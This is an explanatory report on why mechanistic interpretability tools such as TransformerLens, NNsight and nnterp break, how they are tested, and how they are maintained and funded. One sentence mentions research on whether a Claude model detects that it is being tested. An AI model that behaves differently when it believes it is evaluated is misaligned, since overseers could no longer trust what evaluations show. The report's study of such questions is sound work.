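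The dates also make some tools look slightly more active than they are. For several repositories, the catalogues give the date of the last change on any branch (a parallel version of the code), whereas Owotogbe and colleagues counted only commits to the main branch. One small commit is also enough for a tool to count as active for six months. Lucent counted as active in April 2025 because of a change the month before, although it had not had a release for almost four years.

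### Popular does not mean maintained

GitHub stars are a poor guide to which tools are still maintained. In September 2025 the archived Lucid had 4,702 stars, nearly six times as many as NNsight had the following February (820, according to SourcePulse's *nnsight by ndif-team*). Transformer Debugger had 4,110 that same month, 35 more than in April 2025, even though nobody had changed the code. In April 2026, TransformerLens had only 2,593, but its developers and users had proposed 36 changes in the previous 30 days.

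According to SourcePulse's May 2026 record, the LLM Transparency Tool gained 391 stars in the previous 30 days, almost a third of its total. Nobody proposed a change or reported a problem in that time. People can star a repository after reading about it, without ever installing the tool.

Downloads are better evidence of use, but they don't show maintenance either. LIME is inactive but not dead. It has had no release since 26 June 2020, yet DepScope's *lime* lists 112,705 downloads a week, about six times as many as SAELens. Some of these will be automatic installations by other software. LIME may also need little work because, like many robustness tools, it doesn't need access to a model's internals.

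The table leaves out most projects in the field, which are much smaller. Of the 96 repositories in the November 2025 listing from Ecosyste.ms, 43 had one star or none. Many hold the code for a single paper, a student project or a replication of someone else's experiment. The code for *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a paper on multilingual language models, had 80 stars but had not changed for more than a year. The repository for codebook-features, a tool for making a network's activations easier to interpret, had not changed for almost two years.

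Some small tools were active, though. nnterp had only 58 stars, but its developer had updated it within the previous week. The listing isn't a reliable basis for estimating the share of inactive tools, because Ecosyste.ms had not rechecked many of the repositories for months, and some for more than a year.

### What the survivors have in common

Six of the seven tools with an active record belong to a group or project account, and Lucent is the exception. Two of the six lapsed tools, LIME and graphpatch, belong to individuals. A shared account makes it easier for someone else to take over a tool. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, has passed its maintenance to other people. SAELens now belongs to Decode Research, though the TransformerLens README still links to it under Joseph Bloom's personal account. SHAP has the most contributors, with commits from 270 people according to Ecosyste.ms.

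A shared account is not enough to keep a tool maintained, since the other four lapsed tools belong to large companies. In the fairness study by Mim and colleagues, by contrast, industry projects were among the most stable. The difference may arise because "industry" covers very different kinds of project. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists engineers who run models in real products among Captum's intended users. Google presented Lucid as research code, and Meta's licence for the LLM Transparency Tool forbids commercial use. A company has more reason to keep repairing software that its engineers or customers need. This explanation is only a guess, because there are so few tools to compare.

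The surviving toolkits also tend to work with many models. Captum and NNsight accept PyTorch models in general, while Transformer Debugger came with a library for GPT-2 alone. Tools may become more general because people keep maintaining them. SourcePulse's summary of TransformerLens gives its coverage as "over 50" language models, while the current README gives more than 9,000. Years of maintenance made TransformerLens more general, so its present breadth can't explain why people first maintained it.

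Several visual interfaces have also lapsed, including two interactive web applications, Transformer Debugger and the LLM Transparency Tool. Captum's developers retired its visual part, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0 but continued with the rest. An interface gives maintainers a second body of code to look after, often in a different programming language from the analysis. But other visual tools have survived, such as Transformer Explainer, an interactive teaching tool that had been updated within the three weeks before SourcePulse's May 2026 record.

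Part of a tool can also lapse while the tool itself survives, as happened with Captum Insights. Similarly, TransformerLens dropped its functions for working with SAEs in version 2.0, released on 30 May 2024. Its developers were moving them to SAELens, first released less than two months earlier. This was a minor inconvenience for new projects, but anyone who wanted to rerun an older paper's SAE code had to install the old version of TransformerLens or rewrite the code for SAELens.

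## Why do interpretability tools break when models and libraries change?

Interpretability tools break easily because they rely on parts of other people's code that nobody has promised to keep the same. Most programs that use a language model send it text and read its answer, so Hugging Face can rewrite the code in between without affecting them. An interpretability tool attaches hooks to that code, so it can fail after an update that other users don't notice. Sometimes it stops with an error message, but in worse cases it keeps running and gives wrong numbers.

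### Published interfaces and internal parts

A library's public interface is the set of functions, settings and outputs that its developers tell people to use. *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it runs the Transformers library, includes a rule never to break public interfaces. Under this rule, people should be able to keep using a model in the same way once it has worked with the library.

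That interface can return the activations that pass from layer to layer, so researchers who only want to record those may not need a hook. Changing an activation, or recording one from inside a layer, usually means attaching code to the model's internal parts, which the promise does not cover. According to Hugging Face, a clean external interface leaves its engineers free to work on the internals.

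Yet the company also encourages people to read and modify its model code. It keeps the core code for each model in a single file so that a researcher can follow the whole computation there. This helps anyone who studies one model, but it makes a general tool harder to write because the names differ between files. GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h`, for example, while Llama's are at `model.layers`. In October 2025, the library supported more than 400 architectures in about a million lines of code, and one short function for handling word positions appeared in more than 70 files.

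Hugging Face announces some internal changes. In *Release v5.6.0*, for example, it warned that any code calling `self.rotary_fn` inside an attention module would break. A researcher whose script used that function would get an error and could look up the reason.

### Rewriting every model in one form

TransformerLens 1 and 2 avoided the naming problem by running their own model code instead of Hugging Face's. Their developers wrote a single implementation of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and fitted every supported architecture into it. When a user requested a model, the library loaded the model's trained weights into this implementation, so every model had the same hooks at the same points. The name `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` always referred to the activations entering the first layer, whether the model was GPT-2 or Llama, so researchers could reuse an experiment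 on a new model with few changes.

This design also protected users from changes to Hugging Face's model code, but not from changes to every dependency. The developers released version 2.9.1 only to deal with a change in outside software.

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the library's first two versions. Someone had to reimplement each new architecture, so support lagged behind the field and requests for missing models piled up. When version 2.0 came out, the library supported roughly two dozen model families.

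A rewritten model may also compute something slightly different from the original. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer names this as one of the two main problems with adding models, along with many people not knowing how to add one. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists several examples. Version 2.8.1 corrected the "rotary base" for the Llama 3.1 models. Version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to Hugging Face's versions and fixed a fault that made Bloom models produce strange output when they reused stored computations. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary code again.

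The rotary base is a single number, but it affects how the model handles the position of every word. Llama marks positions by rotating pairs of numbers inside its attention heads. At position m, the angle for pair i is m × b^(−2i/d), where b is the rotary base and d is the length of the list that contains the pairs. For a pair halfway along the list, the exponent is −1/2. If the original model uses a base of 500,000, the angle at position 100 is about 0.14 radians. If the copy uses 10,000, a common value in older models, the angle is 1 radian. (These values illustrate the problem and are not taken from the TransformerLens fault.)

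A model with the wrong base still runs without an error message and may still produce plausible text, so the researcher may not notice that they are studying a network nobody trained or uses.

### Wrapping the original code

NNsight leaves Hugging Face's code in place. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that it wraps every module, or named component, of a PyTorch network and gives the user access to that module's inputs, outputs and gradients. In their example, making Llama produce "lie" instead of "truth" takes three lines with NNsight and six with an ordinary hook.

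NNsight runs the original Hugging Face model's code, so the results match that model. Users can often study a new architecture as soon as it appears in the library, without waiting for someone to rewrite it.

The NNsight script finds the component it changes at `lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, an address that comes from Hugging Face's Llama file. The same line does not work for GPT-2, and it may stop working for Llama if Hugging Face renames the component or changes what it returns.

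A tool that rewrites models tends to have trouble when a new model comes out, because somebody has to add support for it. A tool that wraps existing models may work on release day but fail two years later, after an update to a model that the researcher thought was finished.

Updates can also change the numbers a model produces. In a Hugging Face forum post, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reports that the same fine-tuned GPT-2 model gave different outputs for the same input after an upgrade to Transformers 4.48 or later. The difference seemed to be confined to masked positions, which the model is supposed to ignore, but it still changed the scores from a classifier the user had built on top of it. The user could not stay on the old version because it had security vulnerabilities. Wrapping the model with NNsight would not have helped,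 because NNsight reproduces the behavior of whichever version of Transformers is installed, including any changes since the original experiment.

### The silent fault in Transformers 4.54

In mid-2025, Transformers 4.54 changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. *nnterp* reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though it doesn't count them or name any affected papers.

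Suppose a researcher runs eight 20-word prompts together through a model that represents every word with 4,096 numbers. Each layer outputs a tensor, or array of numbers, with the shape 8 × 20 × 4,096. Before version 4.54, the layer returned this tensor inside a tuple, a Python container that can hold several items. Researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the tuple's first item, which was the whole tensor.

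Since version 4.54, the layer has returned the tensor without the container. `output[0]` is still valid Python, but it now selects the tensor's first entry, which is the first prompt.

The researcher wants to know how much a behaviour changes when they add `v`, a list of 4,096 numbers, to the activations of every word. The hook contains the line `output[0].add_(v)`, which changes the activations in place. In this example, the true effect is 0.40 for every prompt.

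| | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| What the layer returns | A tuple containing the tensor | The tensor |
| Shape of `output[0]` | 8 × 20 × 4,096 | 20 × 4,096 |
| Prompts that the hook changes | All eight | Only the first |
| Average effect | (8 × 0.40) / 8 = 0.40 | (1 × 0.40 + 7 × 0) / 8 = 0.05 |

Python raises no error because `v` fits both shapes. The researcher would probably conclude that adding `v` does very little.

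With a batch of one, the first prompt is the only prompt, so both versions change the same activations and give an effect of 0.40. Someone who checked the script on a single example before running the full experiment would not notice the fault.

Other scripts would have stopped with an error. A researcher who wanted to change only the last word of each prompt might have written `output[0][:, -1, :]`, which needs three dimensions, but after the update `output[0]` has only two. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, describes an NVIDIA example that swaps its own layers into a Llama model. The example stopped working because those layers still returned a tuple to code that now needed a tensor. sbhavani dates the problem to version 4.57 instead of 4.54, so the change may have affected different code at different times.

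Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes in its release notes, but none concerns what layers return. The notes do describe a clean-up of the code that handles requests for hidden states and attention values, which probably caused the change. Hugging Face did not break its promise, since a program that only ran the model could still do so in the same way.

Researchers still have to check whether a model component returns a tuple or a tensor. According to NNsight's PyPI page in November 2026, a GPT-2 layer returns a tensor, while the attention component inside it returns a tuple. A researcher who writes `output[0]` for both gets the output for the whole batch from the attention component, but only for the first prompt from the layer.

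NNsight has had a similar problem. In *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution*, davidbau reported that NNsight returned tensors with a batch dimension when the model ran on the user's computer, but without one when it ran on a remote server. Moving an experiment to the server could therefore change what `[0]` selected.

### Adapters over the original code

nnterp and TransformerLens 3 combine the two designs. Both run Hugging Face's code, then use an adapter for each architecture to translate its internal names into a common set.

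nnterp does this on top of NNsight. For GPT-2, it renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`, while the original names keep working. It also provides shortcuts such as `model.layers_output[5]`, which always reads or sets the output tensor of layer 5, whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. A researcher who used this shortcut would not have needed to write `[0]`.

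nnterp covers fewer internal parts than a full toolkit. Dumas, in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, lists helpers for gradients and access to the query, key and value activations inside attention among the features still to add. Reading attention weights is possible for some models, but nnterp has to find an intermediate variable inside Hugging Face's function. *nnterp* warns that a new release of Transformers could break this just by renaming the variable.

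TransformerLens 3, released on 17 April 2026, applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, maps each model onto a few general components, such as embeddings, attention and normalisation, and attaches the same hooks to them. Larson reports that at release it covered 48 architectures and the 9,000 models that use them. The library can load these models, but the developers have not verified all of them from end to end. By June, the README listed more than 50 architecture families.

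Adapters take less work to write than new implementations, and Larson is developing a way for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft them. But adapters refer to Hugging Face's internal names and can break when those names change. A maintainer can then repair the adapter once for everyone, whereas without one, each researcher has to find and fix the problem in their own scripts.

Those repairs have to keep pace with the Transformers library. In January 2026, Hugging Face released version 5, the first major version in five years. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes a new system that can rearrange a model's weights as it loads them. In one example, it combines the separate query, key and value layers of an attention component into a single layer. A tool that attaches a hook to the query layer by name would then have no such layer to attach it to.

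Smaller releases have followed quickly. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.2 on 6 November, which works out to a new minor version about every two weeks since January. Some of these contain breaking changes. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists one in version 5.22.0 that affects code for splitting certain large models across several processors.

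NNsight also went from version 0.5.15 in January to 0.8.4 in November. nnterp depends on both libraries, and its latest release was still 1.3.0 at the end of October. It builds on NNsight's `LanguageModel` class, while NNsight's current examples load models with `TransformersModel` instead. If the NNsight developers drop the older class, somebody will have to update nnterp.

### When the tool itself changes

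A researcher's script can also break because the interpretability tool itself has changed. Meyer admitted in the announcement of TransformerLens 2.0 that code written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. Between those versions, developers had removed or renamed parts of the interface, mostly the names users typed to retrieve particular activations. Meyer found several of these changes while updating old demonstrations, but did not know how many there were and did not think it worth searching for the rest.

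Meyer's solution was to adopt semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases so that users can tell whether an update is safe. In version 2.8.1, the 2 is the major version, the 8 is the minor version and the 1 is the patch. Developers can add features in a minor version and fix faults in a patch, but they may remove something only in a new major version. TransformerLens 3 followed this convention when it removed two functions or settings that Meyer had marked for removal in 2.0, and it still accepts the old hook names alongside the new ones.

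The convention makes breaking changes easier to anticipate, but users still have to read the migration guide. According to the TransformerLens guide, the biggest change of behaviour in version 3 is in how the library prepares a model's weights. The old loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, "folded" and "centred" them by default, while TransformerBridge loads them unchanged.

Folding simplifies the calculation without changing its result. In GPT-2, each main step begins by normalising its input. It subtracts the average, divides by the spread, and multiplies each number by a learned scale. It also adds a learned constant, which can be ignored here. The next operation multiplies the result by another weight. Suppose a number is 1.5 after the division, the scale is 2 and the next weight is 0.4. Without folding, the model computes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Folding combines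 the scale and the weight into 0.8 in advance, so the model computes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A hook between the two operations therefore records 3 without folding and 1.5 with it.

Centring changes the weights so that the activations passed between layers average zero. For example, activations of 1, 2 and 6 would become −2, −1 and 3. The next normalisation subtracts the average anyway, so centring doesn't change the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the next word. By default, the old function also shifted all the scores used to calculate those probabilities by the same amount, which didn't change the probabilities either.

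These differences matter to code that uses the activations directly, such as a script that compares an activation with a fixed threshold or passes it to an SAE trained on centred activations. If a researcher replaced only the line that loads the model, the script could run normally but give different results. To restore the old processing, they would need to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

Scripts that use the old loading function still work as before, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the developers will remove it in the next major version. Some users could not switch immediately because TransformerBridge lacked four of the old loading options at release. One of these, `n_devices`, split a model across several graphics processors, which is often necessary for large models.

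### What tests can catch

nnterp runs a set of quick tests whenever someone loads a model. They check that components return arrays of the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, and that changing an activation changes the output. Another test skips layers and checks that the rest of the computation still follows correctly. Researchers can also run the package's full test suite on their own models.

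*nnterp* reports that these tests caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the first day. The shape test most likely caught it, because `output[0]` had lost a dimension. A test that checked only whether an intervention changed the output would have missed the problem, since the faulty hook still changed the output for one prompt in eight. A stricter test would intervene on a whole batch and check that the output changed for every prompt.

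The verification suite in TransformerLens 3 compares each adapter's output with that of the underlying Hugging Face model, which addresses the numerical mismatches of earlier versions. The suite does not cover Mamba and similar models, which lack ordinary attention. The TransformerLens README lists 81 separate tests for them.

| Test | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final output with Hugging Face's current model | A wrong rotary base in a rewritten model | A hook that reads the wrong component |
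| Compare the final output with a saved copy | An update that changes the model's numbers | A hook that reads the wrong component |
| Check the shape of each activation | A tensor in place of a tuple | Two components of the same shape with their names swapped |
| Change an activation and check that the output changes | A hook that does nothing | A hook that changes one prompt instead of eight |

In the *nnterp* paper, Dumas describes the package's tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and notes that the package could still misidentify a component. The online documentation says that an untested architecture is "probably working correctly" if it loads. Relying on that is reasonable for a first look at a model, but a researcher should test the hooks a result depends on before publishing it.

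Thorough tests also take time and computing power. Even the smallest model in an early Llama family has about seven billion adjustable numbers, too many to load after every code change. Meyer planned to use tiny versions with random weights instead. These can reveal errors in the code for an architecture, but they might miss a wrong setting for one released model, such as its rotary base. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) records that NNsight's developers also limited their automatic tests, running only two files from January 2026 so that the tests would finish sooner, although the same release added several new test files.

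Comparing a tool with Hugging Face's current model also can't reveal an update that changes the model's numbers if the tool wraps that model, because both change in the same way. This comparison would not have detected the change the GPT-2 user reported. Meyer proposed saving each model's outputs and regenerating them periodically to check whether later changes to TransformerLens had altered them. The same method could reveal changes in Transformers, but a maintainer would still have to work out which version was right.

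## Why is it hard to find people and money for maintenance?

When the Transformers library changes, someone has to repair the tools built on it. Researchers get little credit for this work, few grants pay for it, and the people who start these tools often leave for other projects. But lack of support only partly explains why tools are abandoned, because many projects stop when something better replaces them or when nobody needs them any more.

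### Why developers stop

Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, asked developers why their projects were no longer maintained. They took the 5,000 GitHub projects with the most stars in September 2016 and selected those that had gone a year without a commit or whose README announced that maintenance had ended. They received 118 replies and found reasons in another 36 READMEs. They counted 104 failures, excluding projects that their developers considered complete or planned to revive.

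| Reason for stopping | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor replaced the project | 27 |
| Nobody needed it any more | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest, changed jobs or was fired | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflict, legal problems or a company takeover | 6 |

The reasons total 110 because some projects had more than one. Lack of time or interest accounts for 36 of them, about a third.

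Of the 118 developers who replied, 82 had never received any funding for their project, although lack of money is not on the list. Some of those who cited "lack of time" probably lacked it because they weren't paid for the work. One developer started a project during a long vacation, found that it needed five or six hours a day, and stopped after going back to work.

These were popular general-purpose projects, mostly libraries for websites and phones. Of the 27 winning competitors, 12 came from Google or Apple. The proportions may be quite different for research tools, whose developers also have academic careers to think about.

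### Papers earn more credit than upkeep

Biologists use a program called BLAST to search databases for DNA and protein sequences that resemble their own. Staff at the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a US government centre, maintain it, and outsiders have often improved it. Howison and Herbsleb (2013), in *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, traced eight versions made by outsiders and asked why NCBI had merged code from some but not others into the official program.

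| Version | Who made it | Main motive | Code merged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC/Compaq BLAST | A computer maker | Selling hardware | Yes |
| A/G BLAST | Apple, with the biotechnology company Genentech | Selling hardware | Yes |
| Mac OS X version | A biologist, during a daily train commute | Fun | Yes |
| WU-BLAST | A biologist at Washington University | Academic credit | No |
| GPU-BLAST | Two academics | Academic credit | No |
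| CUDA-BLAST, FSA-BLAST and CS-BLAST | Authors of three academic papers | Academic credit | No |

Academics get credit for software when users cite the paper that describes it. If NCBI merged their improvements into BLAST, users would probably keep citing the original BLAST paper, and their contribution would be hard to see. A separate version keeps its own name and citations. One developer thought that, ideally, NCBI would write a new paper with the people who improved the code and ask users to cite that instead.

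The companies had the opposite incentive. Merging meant that NCBI would take over the upkeep, and customers trusted the official version more.

Usefulness and convenience, two explanations Howison and Herbsleb considered, do not fully account for which code NCBI merged. WU-BLAST introduced searches that allow for gaps in a sequence, which many biologists wanted, but NCBI did not merge its code. GPU-BLAST built on a newer version of BLAST that NCBI had designed to be easy to modify, but its code also stayed separate.

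Developers usually maintained the unmerged versions for only a short time. They tended to stop updating their websites without announcing that maintenance had ended. By the time of the study, the links to two of the older versions no longer led to any code. Biologists kept some of the benefit because NCBI wrote its own code for gapped searches and several other ideas.

This is a small study of one program. Howison and Herbsleb could not interview the developers of three of the academic versions, so they inferred those developers' motive from their having published. The incentive is easy to recognise in interpretability, though. NNsight, pyvene and nnterp each have a paper that other researchers can cite, while whoever corrected the rotary base in TransformerLens got a line in the release notes.

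### Starting again instead of joining in

The same incentive favours writing a new library over improving an old one. TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene all let researchers read and change activations, so three teams now repair much the same functions when models change.

Credit is unlikely to be the only reason. NNsight runs a model's original code, which TransformerLens did not do by default until version 3. In 2024 Meyer listed a wrapper for Hugging Face models as one of several ideas for TransformerLens, noted that people had strong opinions on the subject, and expected to discuss the options before choosing. The wrapper was released almost two years later, so a researcher who needed one in 2024 had good reason to look for another tool.

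Joining an existing project can also be difficult. In five of the failed projects that Coelho and Valente studied, volunteers offered to become core developers, but the owners ignored some offers and accepted none. One owner wanted a detailed plan first. Two other projects found new maintainers, who made only minor changes.

Copying the code and continuing under a new name rarely worked either. The typical failed project had 400 copies on GitHub, but for three quarters of the projects, even the most popular copy had at most 13 stars.

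These projects had all failed, so looking only at them understates how often projects are rescued. Coelho and Valente also followed 348 projects that had received five or fewer commits in a year. Thirty-five recovered the next year, 14 of them after attracting new core developers.

### Students, fellows and company teams move on

Much interpretability research depends on people in temporary positions. The Manifund funding request *Compositionality and Ambiguity* warned donors that two project members might leave early because they were applying for jobs and for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It called this "probably a good outcome", which it would be for the two researchers. But when someone in that position has also written a library, their next employer may have no use for it. This may help explain why projects with academic authors had slightly shorter lives in the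 large survey.

A project's "truck factor" is programmers' term for the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project stopped. A tool with one maintainer has a truck factor of one. Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software*, describe both this and grants that end as known risks.

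Their own results are more reassuring. They followed 38 open projects, many of them scientific, for a year from mid-2021. The projects differed widely in funding and staff, yet none was abandoned and only one began a planned shutdown. But a year is short, and the maintainers had volunteered for the study, which they are less likely to do if they are struggling.

A tool can lose its maintainers when their employer moves the whole team or fires them. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, a few weeks before the last change to Transformer Debugger, although no public record connects the two events. One developer in Coelho and Valente's survey stopped working on a project because "I was fired by the company that owns the project".

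### Four maintainers of TransformerLens

TransformerLens has lost its main maintainer three times and survived. Neel Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, where researchers had a private tool called Garcon. On the library's PyPI page, Nanda recalls writing TransformerLens after leaving the company and trying to do independent research. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 26 August 2022 and preserves an older README that credits Garcon as a major inspiration for the core features and names Joseph Bloom as maintainer. Nanda now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

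At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over the library. Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience who had become interested in AI safety, began maintaining it part-time in April.

Meyer found a backlog of proposed changes, many of which had gone unanswered for a long time. Within a month, the project had dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people. The merged changes included support for two new model families, Mixtral and Llama 3.

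So TransformerLens had people willing to write code, but no one with the time to review it, reply to them and merge it. That job is harder to share among occasional volunteers, because the person doing it needs to know the whole library. After the first month, the list of reported problems was still long, and Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year.

The third handover came in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back and Jonah Larson became primary maintainer. Larson, an engineer with ten years' experience, had worked with Meyer at a previous job and heard about the library from him. He had followed the work on version 3 since the summer of 2025 and started contributing that autumn. Meyer stayed available to help finish the release, and the current TransformerLens README lists both as maintainers.

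At least the last two handovers relied on personal contacts. Bloom happened to be talking to Meyer, who had a former colleague who was interested. Larson also had several months to learn the code before taking charge. A student who maintains a tool alone and leaves for a job may not know anyone to hand it to.

Neither Meyer nor Larson came from research, so they have less need to publish papers. Many of the NCBI staff who maintain BLAST also have less need to publish, because they trained as scientists but moved into software careers. Both programs have lasted partly because someone was willing to treat maintenance as their job.

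### The 2025 appeal

People still have to pay for that job. In 2025 the project used Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, to ask for $10,000 in donations for two months of Meyer's work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring. With a total of $30,000, Meyer could manage the library for the rest of the year.

Most of the request described TransformerBridge. Ordinary support appeared only as a use for any additional money.

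Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for the first two months. Manifund's record of Nanda's donations lists $13,000 for TransformerLens, the cost of the first two items. Nanda argued that open tools speed up the work of people outside large organisations, and disclosed that some of Nanda's projects would benefit. Austin Chen added a small donation. Callum McDougall, who had relied on the library to create the AI safety course ARENA, called running such libraries "a neglected and difficult task".

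The appeal therefore raised at least $13,000, but it is unclear whether it reached $30,000. Meyer later wrote on the same page that full-time development "has been funded through the end of the year", without naming the funder. The comment is undated, but Meyer also used it to announce the first test version of TransformerLens 3, so the year was probably 2025. That version covered about 90% of the uses of version 2 and could, in theory, support almost 5,000 models, up from 200.

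If so, the known funding ended a month or two before Larson took over. Larson does not give money as the reason for the change, and the announcement of version 3 does not mention a funder. A search found no later statement of who, if anyone, pays for the work.

### Grants pay for new work

Little of this money seems to go to tools, judging by Nanda's other donations. Nanda is one of Manifund's "regrantors", who receive a budget to give to projects they choose. Nanda's recorded donations total about $587,000. TransformerLens and SAELens together received $19,800 of that, or 3.4%, and Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for language models, received almost as much. The largest donation, $200,000, went to the research organisation Forethought. Other donors may well give tools a smaller share, since Nanda created TransformerLens and cares about open tools.

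Another source of small grants was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million from 2017. It accepted 159 of 825 applications over 11 months, about 19%, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). That figure covers every kind of project, so it does not show whether maintenance applications did worse than research applications.

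Small funders can also have a low truck factor, meaning that they depend on a few people. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed because its managers left. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, donors had trusted the managers personally, so the managers preferred to close the fund when they stepped back.

EA Funds, which housed it, replaced it in 2026 with the Transformative AI Fund, for "anyone starting something new". According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typical grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, and recipients can be individuals, new organisations or existing organisations with new projects. The fund also pays for "infrastructure", but its example is field-building, not software.

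At the rate in the 2025 appeal, a year of Meyer's work would have cost $60,000, which is well within that range. But a plan to keep a four-year-old library working does not fit the description unless the maintainer presents it as a new feature. TransformerBridge was a real improvement and easy to present as a new feature, but it is harder to write a proposal for fixing whatever Hugging Face changes next month.

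EA Funds has a reasonable case for its rule. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and that larger funders already support established organisations. But a library with one or two maintainers is often too old for funders that back pilot projects and too small for the larger ones. Public science agencies can fill some of this gap, as they did with a grant for NDIF, the project that runs NNsight.

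### When a method falls out of favour

A tool for one method also depends on researchers' continued interest in that method. When the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published its first progress update in 2024, its two main goals were to understand SAEs better and to train them on larger models.

In March 2025 the same team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. It had tested whether simple classifiers built on the parts an SAE finds would work better on new kinds of data than classifiers built on ordinary activations, and the results were negative. By the end of the year, Google DeepMind described a broader move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which researchers can measure their progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested in support of this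 change. In that work, simple activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods.

Fashion does not seem to quickly determine which tools survive. SAELens, the main SAE library, was still getting new releases in May 2026, 14 months after the announcement. Since the announcement, Google DeepMind itself has released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and similar networks for its Gemma 3 models.

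Nanda, whose team had made the decision, even gave SAELens $6,800 afterwards. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda praised the organisation behind the library for providing infrastructure to the field, but regretted that Curt, its main member with a research background, had decided to leave. Nanda had asked another researcher, David, to apply for the money. Finding the right person seems to have been at least as much of a problem as the change in fashion.

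One library over 14 months is weak evidence about the longer run. Researchers who have already built experiments on SAEs may keep using the software for years while fewer new people start. Nanda's earlier donations included $70,000 for three projects to study or train SAEs, about ten times the later gift to SAELens. A drop in research money could therefore eventually reduce the number of users who report bugs and contribute fixes.

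General toolkits are less likely to lose users when researchers change methods. Activation steering and SAEs both need hooks into a model, so a researcher who switches from SAEs to steering can keep using TransformerLens or NNsight but no longer needs a program that only trains SAEs.

### Is low funding a mistake?

Donors may be right not to pay for the upkeep of many tools. If a tool will be useful for two years, five years of maintenance is mostly wasted, and the same money could pay for new research.

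Coelho and Valente's survey supports this view. Competition, lack of need and outdated technology account for 61 of the 110 reasons for failure. Another 17 developers considered their projects finished, with few or no further changes needed, and Coelho and Valente did not count those as failures. Users had often left as well. Of the ten failed Ruby projects whose dependent projects Coelho and Valente could count, six had none, though one still had 2,460.

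AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader objection, that mechanistic interpretability as a whole rests on a flawed assumption and has not explained how AI systems behave. It cites Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs. If that is right, maintaining the tools is a poor investment however many people use them. But the essay also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of this research a month after that decision. A donor unsure which side is right has more reason to support general tools, which are useful for both simple and ambitious methods.

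The argument that tools don't stay useful for long works best for code that serves one paper, model or method, and is less convincing for TransformerLens. In a comment on the 2025 appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that more than 500 public repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. At $60,000 a year, Meyer's work would have cost about $120 a year per repository. If only one in ten was still in use, that would rise to $1,200, which is probably still less than the cost of a researcher's time to repair the same faults alone.

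Low funding doesn't show that anyone has made this calculation, either. A rule that favours new projects excludes routine upkeep before a donor considers how many people use the tool or how long they will need it. Paying for a few months at a time, as Nanda did, lets a donor stop funding a tool when it is no longer useful, but it leaves the maintainer looking for the next grant.

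## What does abandoned tooling cost later research?

When an interpretability tool stops working, later researchers may be unable to rerun old results. They may also have to write the same software again, or give up on questions that no working tool supports. Several studies, mostly in other fields, have measured how often old research code fails to run, but they don't separate abandoned code from code that never worked outside its author's computer. The duplicated work and unasked questions are inferred from individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted the hours or experiments lost.

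### Finding and installing old software

The largest of these studies, *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability* (Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues, 2019), comes from biology. It covers 36,702 links to software and data from papers published between 2005 and 2017. Almost 28% of them were unreachable in an automatic test. The share was 41.9% for links from before 2012 and 17.5% for later ones.

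They also chose 98 tools at random and gave students up to two hours to install each one. The students installed 42 by following the instructions exactly. For the rest, they could add missing dependencies and edit the code, which took an average of 70 extra minutes. Overall, 51% of the tools took 15 minutes or less to install, and the students could not install 28% within two hours.

Some installations failed because a dependency was no longer available, as users of abandoned software would expect. Others failed because the code contained invalid folder paths, which may have been wrong from the start. Mangul and colleagues don't say how many failures had each cause. They also didn't test the tools beyond installation, so the study can't show how many would still reproduce a published result.

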